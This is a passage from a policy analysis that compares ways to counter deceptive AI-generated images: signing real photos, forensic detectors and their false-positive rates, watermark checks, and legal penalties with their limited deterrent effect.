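Signatures could still help people recognise real images, a problem that AI labels don't solve. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that many people believed a real news photograph was synthetic. Those who did rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and AI labels did little to correct such mistakes. Labelling real pictures might also reduce the false credibility of unlabelled fakes, known as the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to a 2020 study of news headlines in which adding "verified" labels removed this effect. But people might start to distrust unsigned footage, including footage from witnesses who have to stay anonymous.

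**Forensic detection** looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so it can work on pictures that never had a mark. Friedl argues it may be the only technical remedy against malicious actors and that the Code is wrong to treat it as purely optional. If a detector caught 55% of AI pictures, the rate found for partly altered images in the research cited earlier, that would be well above 2%.

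But if 50 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 28 AI posts and 48 real ones, so most of the flagged posts will be real. Watermark checks wrongly flag far fewer real pictures. OpenAI's checker found no SynthID watermark in any of the 200 real pictures in the X study. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* notes that forensic detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators. They are better suited to choosing posts for human review than to applying labels automatically.

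**Penalties for deceptive use** don't depend on a provenance signal. To punish someone for a fake flood picture, a prosecutor could show that there was no flood and that the person knew it. The same law could cover a real photograph of an old flood presented as a new one, which no AI label would catch. However, punishment comes after the picture has spread, and the culprit may be anonymous or abroad. Marks that survive can help investigators enforce the penalties.

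The model doesn't capture deterrence from penalties because it measures the share of content recognised, not the amount produced. At the starting values, 98 out of 100 deceptive pictures go unrecognised, and doubling the signal's survival rate would reduce that to 96. If fear of punishment halved the number of deceptive pictures, 49 would go unrecognised even with survival unchanged. Nobody has shown that penalties deter people on that scale, and China's published cases don't provide an estimate.
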